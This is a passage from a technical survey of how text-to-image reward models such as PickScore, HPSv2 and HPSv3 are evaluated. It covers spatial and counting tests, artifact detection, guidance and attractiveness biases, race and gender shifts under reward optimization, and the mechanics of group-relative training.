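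In checklists such as T2I-CoReBench, the right answer is always "yes", so a judge's tendency to agree also raises scores. *DEPICT* (2026) instead answers each question twice, once from the image and once from what the prompt implies a faithful image should show, and scores how well the answers agree, so the expected answer can be "no". But the same model writes the questions and gives both answers, so if it misunderstands a word in the prompt, both answers can be wrong and still agree.

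## Tests that change the content or introduce defects

Suppose a prompt asks for a red cup to the left of a blue plate. One image is sharp and warmly lit, with the cup on the left. The other is flat and slightly blurred, with the cup on the right. Most people will choose the first image, and even a reward model that can't distinguish left from right will probably score it higher. That counts as a correct prediction, but it doesn't show whether the model responded to the lighting or to the cup's position.

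The two images in most preference pairs differ in style, flaws and content at once, so researchers can't tell from these pairs which of the three a reward model relies on. To find out, they have to change one and hold the others constant.

### One image, two prompts

In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) score the same image against two prompts, one that describes it correctly and one that doesn't. They count how often the correct prompt gets the higher score.

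The reasoning is easiest to follow if the score is split into two parts:

score(image, prompt) = appeal(image) + match(image, prompt)

A reward model's score can be split into appeal, which is the image's average score over all prompts, and match, which is the remainder. In an ordinary preference pair, both parts can differ. When a test scores the same image with two different prompts, the appeal cancels out, so sharpness, colour and style can't decide the result on their own. The difference between the two scores depends only on the match.

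Su and colleagues built the test from existing collections of visual puzzles. Winoground has pairs of captions that use the same words in a different order. SugarCrepe adds, replaces or swaps a detail in a correct caption. WhatsUp and part of CV-Bench test spatial relations, and another part of CV-Bench tests counting. The table shows the percentage correct on some of these tests, the average over all eight, and ordinary preference accuracy on ImageRewardDB.

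| Model | ImageRewardDB | Winoground | Added detail (SugarCrepe) | WhatsUp | CV-Bench relations | CV-Bench counting | Average of eight visual tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.1 | 55.4 | 89.9 | 48.9 | 53.5 | 57.8 | 68.2 |
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 56.8 | 96.1 | 52.0 | 51.8 | 55.6 | 68.5 |
| PickScore | 61.6 | 54.6 | 81.6 | 50.6 | 51.7 | 52.8 | 63.8 |
| HPSv2 | 65.7 | 54.2 | 91.9 | 50.0 | 48.9 | 56.2 | 66.3 |
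| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 66.9 | 79.9 | 85.9 | 79.1 | 62.7 | 76.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.6 | 83.4 | 98.3 | 97.0 | 89.2 | 70.5 | 89.4 |

PickScore and HPSv2 score within two points of chance on both spatial tests. They do much better when the wrong caption mentions something that isn't in the picture. This fits a known weakness of CLIP-style models, which detect the things a caption names but largely miss how the words connect them. HPSv3 is far better at spatial relations, but worse than HPSv2 and ImageReward at rejecting an added detail.

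Qwen2.5-VL-7B is a general vision-language model with no preference training. Its score is the probability that it answers "yes" to "Is this a good image of: [prompt]?". It beats HPSv3 by 16.5 points on Winoground and 11 on WhatsUp, while HPSv3 leads by 10.2 points on ImageRewardDB. Su and colleagues describe HPSv3 as a fine-tuned version of this model and conclude that preference training weakened its visual reasoning.

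Ma and colleagues report that HPSv3 was trained from the older Qwen2-VL, so some of the gap in that comparison may be the difference between two generations of Qwen. Su and colleagues' own training experiments, described below, are better evidence for erosion.

The fixed-image test also requires a common baseline for scores across prompts, which ordinary preference training doesn't set. A reward model can therefore score some prompts higher than others regardless of the image. On Winoground, where each caption is correct for one of two images, a reward model with large differences between prompts would choose the same caption for both images and score exactly 50%, even if it ranked images well for any single prompt.

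Unusual prompts can cause a similar bias. *CROC* (Leiter, Asano and colleagues, 2025) ran some tests that compared two prompts for one image and others that compared two images for one prompt. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, PickScore's accuracy at comparing prompts was 0.80 when the correct prompt put an object in its usual setting, such as a sheep in a field, and 0.74 when it put the object somewhere unexpected, such as a city. The unusual setting made almost no difference when PickScore compared images.

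### One prompt, two images

In practice, reward models compare images made from the same prompt. *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling* (Tang, Feng et al., 2026) tests such comparisons while keeping differences in style small. GPT-5 wrote a description of a scene with several objects, then changed one to three of the spatial relations. In one example, a frying pan on the left burner and a kettle on the right burner swap places. The same generator then made an image from each version.

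Human reviewers discarded a pair if the first image broke the original prompt or if both images had the same layout. The reward model scored both images against the original prompt. The test set has 365 pairs:

| Model | One relation changed | Two or three changed | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 43.3 | 49.1 | 46.3 |
| ImageReward | 43.9 | 51.3 | 47.9 |
| PickScore | 46.1 | 55.1 | 50.9 |
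| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.2 | 63.2 | 60.2 |
| HPSv3 | 60.6 | 69.7 | 65.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 71.1 | 81.6 | 76.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.5 | 92.4 | 89.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.3 | 96.8 | 95.1 |
| SpatialScore | 93.9 | 97.8 | 95.8 |

With 365 pairs, the margin of error is about five points, so HPSv2.1, ImageReward and PickScore are indistinguishable from guessing. Both images in a pair share a prompt, so a bias between prompts can't explain this. These three reward models fail to detect misplaced objects in scenes like these.

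Tang and colleagues trained their own reward model, SpatialScore, on 80,000 pairs made in much the same way as the test pairs. It scored 95.8%, judging about three more pairs correctly than Gemini 2.5 Pro. This shows that a 7-billion-parameter model can learn this task, but not that it judges spatial relations better than Gemini in general.

HPSv3 scores five points higher than Qwen2.5-VL-7B here, the reverse of Su and colleagues' result. The prompts are longer and contain several relations at once. The Qwen model also had to pick between two images shown together, while HPSv3 scored each one separately. Even if preference training makes a model worse in some ways, a general model of the same size without that training isn't necessarily a better judge of complicated scenes.

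Leiter and colleagues also tested reward models on images that a person had checked. They generated 56,000 images for difficult prompts, such as "a red ring finger" or "a person and no car", and a reviewer removed more than half because they didn't show what the prompt asked for. When comparing two images for one prompt, PickScore averaged at most 70% correct, while VQAScore averaged at least 85%. Every open metric they tested was wrong on at least 24% of the cases about body parts.

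### Three remedies that failed

Su and colleagues studied the effect of preference training under controlled conditions by training a smaller vision-language model, Qwen3-2B, on ImageRewardDB. Its preference accuracy rose from 55.3% to 66.3%, but its average on the eight visual tests fell from 85.4% to 78.4%. The average for SmolVLM2, a different model of similar size, fell from 76.1% to 69.4%. Su and colleagues then tried three ways to prevent this loss.

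The simplest remedy Su and colleagues tried was to change the model less. Instead of retraining the last nine layers of the language part, as in the standard set-up, they retrained only four, or used LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. Both methods kept slightly more of the visual ability but lost preference accuracy, and neither came close to the original model on the visual tests. Versions saved earlier in training did even worse on those tests, so stopping sooner wouldn't have helped.

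Weight merging blends the original and retrained models, weight by weight:

merged weight = (1 − λ) × original weight + λ × retrained weight

No value of λ gave better preference accuracy than the fully retrained model (λ = 1). Visual accuracy at intermediate values was lower than a straight line between the two end points would predict, and it was especially low when λ was small. In other applications, a blend sometimes keeps the strengths of both models.

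The last remedy kept the "yes" probability as the score and trained it directly on preference pairs, instead of adding a small network to output a score. This preserved most of the visual ability but lowered preference accuracy by about two points. One reason may be that two probabilities can differ by at most 1, so the Bradley–Terry formula can never give the preferred image more than a 73% chance, however clear the choice is.

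Visual accuracy fell much less when the model kept its original way of answering. Part of the loss may therefore come from the new scoring network failing to use information the model still has, rather than from the model forgetting it during preference training.

### CrossPairs

Changing the training data was the remedy that worked. Su and colleagues turned their test into a training method, CrossPairs, in which each pair is one image with a correct and an incorrect caption. They made 37,444 such pairs from existing visual datasets by swapping the colours or materials of two objects in the caption, reversing a relation such as "left of", or changing a count by one. These pairs made up about 24% of the training data, and the rest came from ImageRewardDB. The same Bradley–Terry loss works for both kinds of pair.

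CrossPairs include a comparison between prompts, which ordinary pairs lack, but they contain no information about which image is more attractive, so the reward model has to be trained on both kinds.

| Version of Qwen3-2B | ImageRewardDB | Winoground | WhatsUp | CV-Bench relations | CV-Bench counting | Average of eight visual tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.3 | 75.9 | 91.2 | 87.3 | 60.4 | 85.4 |
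| Trained on preferences only | 66.3 | 66.8 | 73.2 | 78.9 | 59.0 | 78.4 |
| Trained on preferences and CrossPairs | 66.3 | 71.6 | 92.2 | 74.5 | 71.7 | 85.3 |

Adding CrossPairs restored the average without reducing preference accuracy. The counting score rose well above its original level, but the Winoground score recovered only about half its loss, and accuracy on CV-Bench relations fell further.

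The form of the training pairs also mattered. When Su and colleagues trained on the same visual datasets in ordinary question-and-answer form, alongside the preference pairs, the visual average reached only 82.2% and preference accuracy was 65.2%.

CrossPairs have the same form as the visual tests, so good results on those tests might partly reflect training on that format. *MJ-Bench* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024) provides an independent check, with human-verified pairs of generated images in which one image follows the shared prompt better. Training on CrossPairs raised accuracy on these pairs from 62.4% to 68.0%, slightly below HPSv3's 69.0%. Accuracy rose by about eight or nine points for spatial relations and counting, and from 61.5% to 68.4% for actions, which the CrossPairs data doesn't target.

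Su and colleagues next used their reward model for best-of-n selection and measured the selected images with GenEval, the object-detector test described earlier. The table shows the percentage of images that passed when each reward model chose the best of 50:

| Reward model | SD-Turbo | FLUX.1-schnell |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.3 | 75.7 |
| HPSv2 | 57.9 | 71.8 |
| PickScore | 60.0 | 71.6 |
| HPSv3 | 62.4 | 75.5 |
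| Trained with CrossPairs | 64.5 | 78.1 |

With FLUX.1-schnell, increasing the number of candidates from 4 to 50 raised the pass rate by 6.3 points for the CrossPairs model but only 1.5 points for PickScore. Extra candidates do little to improve faithfulness if the reward model doesn't score the faithful ones higher.

CrossPairs account for only part of the lead over HPSv3. The version trained on preferences alone was only slightly worse at selection, and for some combinations of generator and number of candidates it was no worse. The starting model and training set-up probably explain much of the remaining lead.

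### Clean images against flawed ones

A reward model can also miss defects such as a third arm or a melted tennis racket, which spoil an image even when it shows everything in the prompt. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, put together 202 image pairs, each with a clean and a visibly flawed image for the same prompt. If a reward model gave both images the same score, they counted it as half correct.

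| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM (match with the prompt) | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO (object detector) | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
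| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

The margin of error is about seven points, so HPSv2 is no better than guessing, while the aesthetic predictor scored the flawed images higher more often than chance would explain. In one pair, for the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", HPSv2 gave the clean image 0.227 and the flawed one 0.290. That gap is more than half the difference between the lowest and highest average scores of the public generators described earlier.

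The low figures for Grounding DINO and ORM have a different cause. Both check whether the image shows what the prompt asks for, and a handbag with a warped handle still matches a prompt for a handbag, so they gave most pairs identical scores. When the scores differed, the clean image scored higher about three times out of four.

ArtifactReward, Hong and colleagues' own detector, gives Qwen2.5-VL-7B the image and a question about artifacts. The score is the probability that the model answers "no". A program repeatedly rewrote the question in response to mistakes on about 200 labelled images. Hong and colleagues don't say whether the 202 test pairs were kept separate from those images, so the 80% may be too high. Even if the figure is accurate, ArtifactReward was designed for this one task, while the models it is compared with had to predict overall preference or a match with the prompt.

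The source of the flawed images also matters. Hong and colleagues study generators trained on rewards, including HPSv2. If their flawed images came from such generators, the test would be unusually hard for those rewards, because training on a reward favours the flaws it overlooks. HPSv2 might then do better than 53% on images from a generator that was not trained on a reward. The harder test is still the relevant one for anyone who wants to train a generator with HPSv2.

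MJ-Bench avoids this selection effect by damaging good images. Chen and colleagues masked a face, limb or object and had another model repaint the area badly. Separately, they blurred some images. HPSv2.1 ranked the original above the blurred version 88.6% of the time, but above the distorted version 51.7% of the time, and 37.1% for distorted limbs. The benchmark counts a win only when the original scores higher by a set margin, so a figure below 50% doesn't mean that HPSv2.1 preferred the distorted limbs. The results still suggest that HPSv2.1 detects a loss of sharpness much more reliably than bad anatomy.

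General vision-language models have had trouble with anatomy too. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (AAAI 2026), Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson rendered a 3D human body with either normal or impossible joint positions. A human evaluator classified 78.2% of the images correctly, while GPT-4o got 51.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 52.0%. The models often classified energetic but possible poses, such as kicking a football, as impossible. Both models date from 2024, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones. But fine-tuning in the same study gave only 57.6% accuracy on anatomy, compared with 91.2% on the positions of objects, which suggests that anatomy is harder to learn.

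### How often the missing abilities matter

These tests concentrate on difficult cases, so a score near 50% shows that a reward model lacks an ability, but not how often anyone would notice. For example, failing to distinguish left from right doesn't matter when the prompt asks for a watercolour portrait and doesn't mention either.

Parthasarathy and colleagues had more than 40 AI researchers compare pairs of images from 14 open generators. The researchers rated each pair on aesthetics, artifacts, anatomy, composition, style and the presence of the requested objects, and gave an overall preference. Their overall preference correlated strongly with every attribute except the presence of the requested objects, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall ratings did correlate strongly with that attribute.

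People may still mind missing objects. If both images in most pairs contained everything the prompt named, that attribute could rarely have influenced the choice. The study also can't show which attributes reward models use, since PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward give only an overall score. PickScore correlated best with people's overall ratings, at 0.50, despite its failures on spatial relations.

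Su and colleagues' two versions of Qwen3-2B allow a more direct estimate. The version with CrossPairs was much better at positions and counts, but both scored 66.3% on ImageRewardDB and differed by only 0.4 points on 500 pairs from Pick-a-Pic. On the mix of prompts and images in those datasets, better visual reasoning did not measurably improve agreement with people.

Su and colleagues also used each of these two reward models to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on ordinary Pick-a-Pic prompts. The generator's GenEval score fell from about 46% after 10 rounds to 39% after 50 with the preference-only version, but rose to 61.5% with CrossPairs. The aesthetic predictor's average score was 6.42 for both trained generators.

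Su and colleagues used only 10 sampling steps and no guidance, which made the starting point artificially low. Kamath and colleagues measured 69.8% on GenEval for the older Stable Diffusion 3 Medium without reward training, so 61.5% is not a strong result in itself. Su and colleagues also used automatic measures rather than human votes for these comparisons.

Still, a weakness that did not affect preference accuracy turned a gain in faithfulness into a loss. Some developers now add separate checks for this reason. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) combines a preference score with one reward for including requested content, another for avoiding unwanted additions, and a penalty for known kinds of reward hacking.

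## Tests that change how the image looks

Changing how an image looks can raise its score even if the subject stays the same. Researchers have tested this by strengthening the guidance, increasing the colour saturation, adding detail and editing people's faces.

A reward model may score an image higher after such a change because people like the change and the model learned that preference. But people may instead dislike the change or not care about it, in which case the score no longer matches their preferences. Only human judgements of the same change can show which explanation is right, and several of these studies didn't collect any.

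### Stronger guidance

*Guidance Matters* gives an example with Stable Diffusion XL and the prompt "An astronaut riding a horse." Raising the guidance scale from 5.5 to 20 increased the HPSv2 score from 31.45 to 32.60, although the image had begun to degrade. If HPSv2's learned scaling factor is 100, the model predicts from that gap that 76% of people would prefer the image made at 20.

Averages over 100 Pick-a-Pic prompts rose less steadily:

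| Guidance scale | HPSv2 × 100 | ImageReward | HPSv3 | PickScore | Aesthetic predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 28.51 | 0.85 | 6.84 | 22.50 | 6.11 |
| 8.9 | 29.05 | 0.99 | 7.61 | 22.64 | 6.10 |
| 13.5 | 28.80 | 0.91 | 7.20 | 22.40 | 6.00 |
| 15.1 | 29.30 | 1.03 | 7.62 | 22.61 | 5.99 |

All four preference models score the images higher at a guidance scale of 8.9 than at 5.5. Their scores all dip at 13.5, perhaps because the test runs differed in something besides the scale. PickScore rises no further after 8.9, and the aesthetic predictor's score falls throughout. *Guidance Matters* concludes that these two do not show the bias over the full range from 5.5 to 20, but its discussion still lists PickScore among the affected metrics.

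Stronger guidance may have made the images slightly more faithful to their prompts, which would justify some of the increase. On GenEval, the object-detector test, ordinary guidance scored 55.8% at a scale of 5.5 and between 56.1% and 59.6% in eight runs at higher scales. The paper instead treats this as further evidence of bias.

In another test, researchers changed only the saturation of 20 real photographs from MS-COCO, to separate the effect of colour from that of faithfulness. HPSv2 scores rose significantly with saturation for 14 of the 20, and so did ImageReward scores.

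People also like stronger guidance, up to a point. Pick-a-Pic users usually preferred a scale of 9 to a scale of 3, so the reward models match human preference in that range. They probably don't at a scale of 20, but *Guidance Matters* has no human votes, so it can't show the scale at which the scores stop matching what people prefer.

### Comparing methods at matched guidance

Researchers often test a new sampling method by comparing its reward scores with those of ordinary guidance. If the method also strengthens the guidance, it can score higher for that reason alone.

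To check for this, *Guidance Matters* calculates an effective guidance scale. Let d be the difference between the prompted and unprompted estimates at one sampling step, which ordinary guidance multiplies by the guidance scale. The paper splits any other method's estimate into three parts:

method's estimate = unprompted estimate + ω × d + remainder

The remainder is at right angles to d, and ω is the effective guidance scale at that step. The paper averages ω over all steps. The fair comparison for a method with an effective scale of 8 is ordinary guidance at 8, because ordinary guidance can provide everything except the remainder.

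The paper applied this to eight methods with Stable Diffusion XL. The table shows how often each method's image scored higher than one made with ordinary guidance on the 3,200 prompts of the HPSv2 benchmark. Each cell gives the win rate against ordinary guidance at a scale of 5.5, then at the method's own effective scale. The last column averages the win rates on HPSv2, ImageReward, PickScore, CLIP similarity and the aesthetic predictor.

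| Method | Effective scale | HPSv2 | PickScore | Aesthetic predictor | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Sampling | 12.4 | 91 → 72 | 70 → 65 | 59 → 67 | 70 → 62 |
| CFG++ | 9.1 | 83 → 66 | 51 → 43 | 44 → 48 | 61 → 53 |
| SAG | 7.4 | 80 → 64 | 55 → 50 | 61 → 64 | 60 → 53 |
| SEG | 6.1 | 70 → 66 | 37 → 34 | 57 → 58 | 52 → 49 |
| PAG | 6.0 | 68 → 65 | 44 → 43 | 57 → 58 | 53 → 51 |
| TDG | 8.3 | 67 → 47 | 55 → 50 | 42 → 47 | 56 → 48 |
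| FreeU | 7.4 | 63 → 50 | 26 → 21 | 51 → 55 | 47 → 42 |
| APG | 13.3 | 18 → 19 | 47 → 44 | 51 → 51 | 41 → 41 |

The paper concludes that most of the claimed improvements come largely from stronger guidance. The average win rates support this, since only Z-Sampling's stays well above 50%. But on HPSv2 alone, five methods still win at least 64% of comparisons at matched guidance. These five methods may improve the images in some other way, or they may raise HPSv2 scores through another of its biases.

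The researchers built TDG to show how easily a method can look good. It randomly blanks out half of the prompt, makes a third estimate from the rest, and steers away from both that estimate and the unprompted one. They searched for the settings with the highest HPSv2 win rate. TDG then won 67% of comparisons against ordinary guidance at 5.5, which would normally be taken as a clear improvement, but only 47% at matched guidance. The same problem occurred with HPSv3, where TDG's win rate on the 100 Pick-a-Pic prompts fell from 59% to 49% after matching.

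The same bias may lower the scores of APG, which is meant to prevent the oversaturation that strong guidance causes. Its images win only 18% of comparisons on HPSv2. If people prefer its more natural colours, HPSv2 penalizes a real improvement.

### Richly detailed images

Ba, Zhang and colleagues, in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (2025), describe a bias against elaborate images. They argue that reward models built on CLIP and BLIP give an image a lower score when it contains rich detail that the prompt doesn't mention. Their explanation treats CLIP similarity as roughly

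similarity ≈ shared information / √(information in the prompt × information in the image)

Suppose a prompt contains 4 units of information and two images each show all 4. If the first image contains 9 units in total, its similarity is 4/√36, or 0.67. If the second contains 16 units, its similarity is 4/√64, or 0.50, although it is just as faithful to the prompt. CLIP doesn't calculate this ratio, so the formula illustrates the idea but doesn't prove it.

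Ba and colleagues had a language model add details of style and texture to 800 short prompts. They generated images from both versions with six generators and scored the images, apparently against the short prompts. For every generator, the images from the expanded prompts scored lower on ImageReward, HPS and PickScore but higher on the aesthetic predictor.

PickScore fell by 0.02 to 0.29 points, which predicts that 49% to 43% of people would choose the more detailed image. For most of the generators, the predicted split was close to even.

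Another test in the paper suggests the opposite. It compares images that Pick-a-Pic users had chosen with detailed images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a much newer generator. PickScore ranked the detailed image higher in 75% of pairs, HPSv2 in 72%, ImageReward in 58% and CLIP in 53%. Ba and colleagues count the remaining cases as errors because they assumed the detailed image was always better, but nobody had voted on these pairs.

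The paper's own reward model ranked the detailed image higher every time, probably because it had learned to recognize images from that generator. On pairs with real human choices, its rankings matched those choices 66% of the time, compared with 75% for PickScore.

In the closest human evidence, ten annotators compared images for 300 prompts and preferred a generator trained with one of the team's new rewards, which uses only the image, to the original generator 71% of the time. This suggests that people liked the look this reward encourages, but not that they would have chosen the more detailed images in the earlier tests. Someone who asks for a cup may not want the flowers and candles that a longer prompt adds, and in that case a slightly lower score for the more detailed image is right.

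### Attractive faces

In the ranking experiment described earlier, Mannering and colleagues found that participants preferred attractive faces both when the instructions mentioned fidelity or quality (p = 0.0018) and when they mentioned aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006). The comparison used only real photographs, so participants were not reacting to a generator's mistakes. However, they rated each face's attractiveness from 0 to 100 after ranking it, so the ranking may have influenced the ratings.

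To see whether reward models share this tendency, the team edited 100 portraits with a program that strengthens or weakens one attribute at a time, such as blond hair or a pointed nose. They made four edits to each portrait for each of 40 attributes, which gave 16,000 images, and the reward models scored these against the prompt "a photo of a face".

The strength of the "attractive" edit correlated with the score at 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS. No other attribute had a stronger correlation with any of these four. For ImageReward the correlation was 0.30, and it disappeared when a language model wrote a separate caption for each image. The effect may be weaker for ImageReward because its instructions to annotators put the least emphasis on personal taste.

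The "attractive" attribute was not among the five strongest for plain CLIP or the aesthetic predictor. PickScore and HPSv2.1 are fine-tuned from CLIP, so they probably learned the tendency from human choices.

An edit that makes a face more attractive may also make it look younger or change the image quality. The team therefore tested HPSv3 on unedited photographs from two collections with attractiveness labels, and its scores correlated with the labels at 0.35 in both. For faces that five generators produced from ordinary prompts, the correlations for PickScore, HPSv2.1, HPSv3 and MPS ranged from 0.07 to 0.35. The effect is therefore weaker in normal use than the edited portraits suggest.

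A simple correction removes much of the correlation. The team trained a separate model to predict attractiveness and adjusted each reward score in proportion to the prediction. This reduced the correlation from 0.33 to 0.09 for HPSv3 scores of Stable Diffusion 3.5 images.

Public voting sites could have the same problem, because they rank generators by users' choices. Their ratings, like Elo ratings in chess, go up with each win and down with each loss. Mannering and colleagues simulated such a ranking with their participants' votes. From each set of four faces, they picked the less attractive photograph and the more attractive generated face. The generated faces finished 124 points ahead, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons.

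They then picked the more attractive photograph and the less attractive generated face, and the photographs led by 12 points. These faces differed much less in attractiveness than those in the first comparison (64 against 54, compared with 34 against 68), so a smaller lead was likely. Because the team selected the pairs, the 124 points show how much attractiveness could distort a ranking, but they don't measure the distortion in any existing ranking.

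### Race and gender

*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on matched images in which the person's apparent race or gender changes and most other things stay the same. HPSv2 and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest on average and images of Asian people lowest, even when the prompt contained a negative word such as "dishonest". VQAScore, which measures faithfulness with a single question, ranked images of White people above those of Black people for positive prompts and below them for negative ones.

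Scores for images of men and women differed most when the prompt named an occupation. Images tended to score higher when the person's gender matched the majority in that job in the United States. However, men also scored higher in many majority-female occupations, while women did not score higher in majority-male ones. Some matched images also differed in details such as earrings or facial hair, so appearance unrelated to race or gender may account for some of the score differences.

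The team then examined how raising an image's score changes the people in it. They used ReNO, which leaves the generator unchanged and repeatedly adjusts the starting noise to increase the reward. None of the prompts asked for sexual content or exposed skin, and some described ordinary scenes, such as "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike". With PickScore as the reward, the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsuitable rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The area of exposed skin also increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

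In another test, Abdel Magid and colleagues started from images of people of different races and used prompts that didn't mention race, such as a photo of a doctor working in a hospital. They then used ReNO to raise the images' reward scores. Of the people who were not White in the starting images, a classifier labelled 89% as White afterwards when the reward was HPSv2, 76% when it was ImageReward and 36% when it was plain CLIP. People who were already White nearly always stayed White.

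The generators may be partly responsible. They tend to show White people for such prompts, and the researchers had to search for starting noise that gave other results. Any adjustment to that noise might therefore move the image back toward the generator's usual output. But when the researchers adjusted the noise to lower the score instead, people who were not White mostly kept their apparent race, which suggests that the reward models cause much of the change. The classifier may also have mislabelled some images, since it relied on CLIP to judge which group a face most resembled.

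The direction of the gender change varies. ImageReward turned more than 39% of the images of women into ones the classifier labelled male. In a ReNO test on 300 face portraits with HPSv2.1 as the reward, Mannering and colleagues found that 61 faces changed from male to female and 3 from female to male.

It is unclear how much of this bias comes from human votes. Abdel Magid and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that found gender and racial preferences in the datasets behind HPS and PickScore, so the reward models may have learned some of the bias from voters. But CLIP, which wasn't trained on preferences, also turned many people White, so votes can't be the only source.

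### Prompts that ask for an unpolished image

If voters like vivid colours and attractive faces, high scores for both can be defended as accurate predictions, since a preference model should reflect preferences. This defence is fair when the prompt doesn't specify the appearance, but weaker when the user requests something plain, blurred or ugly, because they presumably want that.

Mannering and colleagues gave the generator PixArt-α the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". The images had an average predicted attractiveness of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 20 rounds of ReNO with HPSv2.1 as the reward, the average was 0.87. The HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348 while the images moved away from what the prompt asked for. With SDXL-Turbo, the average attractiveness rose from 0.49 to 0.69.

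Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ran a broader test with what they call anti-aesthetic prompts. They took 300 captions of everyday photographs and had a language model add traits that annotators usually mark down, such as poor lighting or clashing colours. Generators made one image from each original caption and one from the altered prompt. A vision-language model decided which of the two fitted the altered prompt better, and its ratings agreed well with those of human evaluators. Each reward model then scored both images against the altered prompt:

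| Model | Better-fitting image scored higher |
|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| MPS | 70.6% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| HPS | 83.5% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| GPT-5 (chat version) | 85.3% |
| CLIP, no preference training | 91.3% |
| BLIP, no preference training | 96.5% |

HPSv3 did worse than random guessing. For one prompt that asked for a noisy, badly lit picture without background detail, it gave the clean image 11.56 and the image that followed the prompt 0.17. CLIP and BLIP did best, so the other models' poor results don't come from prompts that are too hard for small models to understand.

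The published figures imply that the unpolished image was almost always the right answer, so a model that simply scored unpolished images higher would also have done well. The paper's AUROC figures partly correct for this, though they rest on few cases where the polished image was right. They show the same pattern, with 0.89 for BLIP, 0.81 for CLIP, 0.71 for PickScore and 0.39 for HPSv3. Guessing would give 0.5.

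The ranking of the reward models roughly follows how their annotators worked. HPS and PickScore were trained on users' choices between images for their own prompts, and both usually gave the higher score to the image that matched the prompt. HPSv2.1 and HPSv3 were trained mainly on the choices of hired annotators, whose instructions gave a lot of weight to appearance. The models also differ in size and training images, so the instructions may not be the only cause.

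A more tightly controlled test changed only the expression on a face. Guo and colleagues generated images of happy people, then had an image editor make them angry, afraid or sad. Given a prompt describing the negative emotion, HPSv3 scored the matching face higher than the happy one in only 19% of cases for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. HPSv2 did so in 70%, 64% and 88% of cases, and BLIP in 96%, 79% and 95%.

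The team also tested 2,928 real photographs with deliberate effects such as blur, film grain or extreme exposure. A language model wrote two captions for each photograph, one that named the effect and one that described only the content. Z-Image-Turbo then generated a clean image from the content-only caption. HPSv3 scored both images against the caption that named the effect, and the clean image scored 5.90 points higher on average. For photographs that imitated damaged or degraded film, the gap was 13.2 points.

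That comparison also sets a photograph against a generated image, so they differ in more than the effect. The clean image may match the content of the caption more closely because it was generated from a nearly identical caption. But the size of the gap depended heavily on the effect, which suggests that HPSv3 penalizes the style itself.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models find pleasing images, as the models' makers claim, but they object to that goal. They also answer the argument that pleasing the majority is a sensible default by saying that a generator can keep that default and still follow an explicit request for something else.

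None of these tests asked people which image they liked better. The human evaluators in the anti-aesthetic study judged only which image followed the prompt. Annotators following the HPDv2 rules might well have ranked the clean image first, so HPSv3 may correctly predict the choices of people like its annotators but not those of the person who wrote the prompt.

More votes of the same kind wouldn't necessarily help someone with unusual tastes because, as Guo and colleagues point out, those tastes would appear in exactly the disagreements that HPSv3's training filter discards. PickScore's 85% suggests that a reward model trained on human choices can still follow most requests for an unpolished image.

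## Training a generator against a reward score

In the tests described so far, researchers chose how to change an image and checked the effect on its score. During training, the generator changes in whatever way raises the score, including ways nobody thought to test.

In the usual experiment, researchers train a generator on one reward, save a copy at regular intervals, and have every copy generate images from the same held-out prompts. They then score the images with that reward and with several measures that had no influence on the training. If quality is improving, most of these other measures should rise along with the reward score. If they fall while the reward score rises, reward hacking is a likely explanation.

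### How group-relative training works

Most of the experiments in this section use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that researchers first developed for language models. One round of training on a diffusion or flow model goes as follows:

1. The generator makes a group of images from one prompt, often 8 or 24. A flow sampler normally follows a fixed path from its starting noise, so the program adds some fresh noise at every step. Each step is then a random draw from a bell curve centred on the network's estimate, and the program can calculate how probable that draw was.
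2. The reward model scores the finished images.
3. The program converts each score into an advantage, which shows how far the image is above or below the rest of its group.
4. The program adjusts the generator's weights to make the steps behind above-average images more probable and those behind below-average images less probable. A cap limits how much any one probability can influence the update.
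5. In many versions, a penalty discourages the generator from moving away from the original model.

The standard formula for the third step is

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Subtracting the group's mean score removes the effect of the prompt, since some prompts score higher than others whatever the image. Dividing by the standard deviation puts all groups on the same scale, but also removes information about how much the scores within each group varied.

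| Image | Group with close scores | Group with spread-out scores | Advantage in either group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3010 | 0.20 | −1.34 |
| B | 0.3012 | 0.25 | −0.45 |
| C | 0.3014 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| D | 0.3016 | 0.35 | 1.34 |

The close group has a mean of 0.3013 and a standard deviation of about 0.000224. Image D is 0.0003 above the mean, which is 0.0003/0.000224 = 1.34 standard deviations. In the other group, the gaps and the standard deviation are both 250 times larger, so the result is the same.

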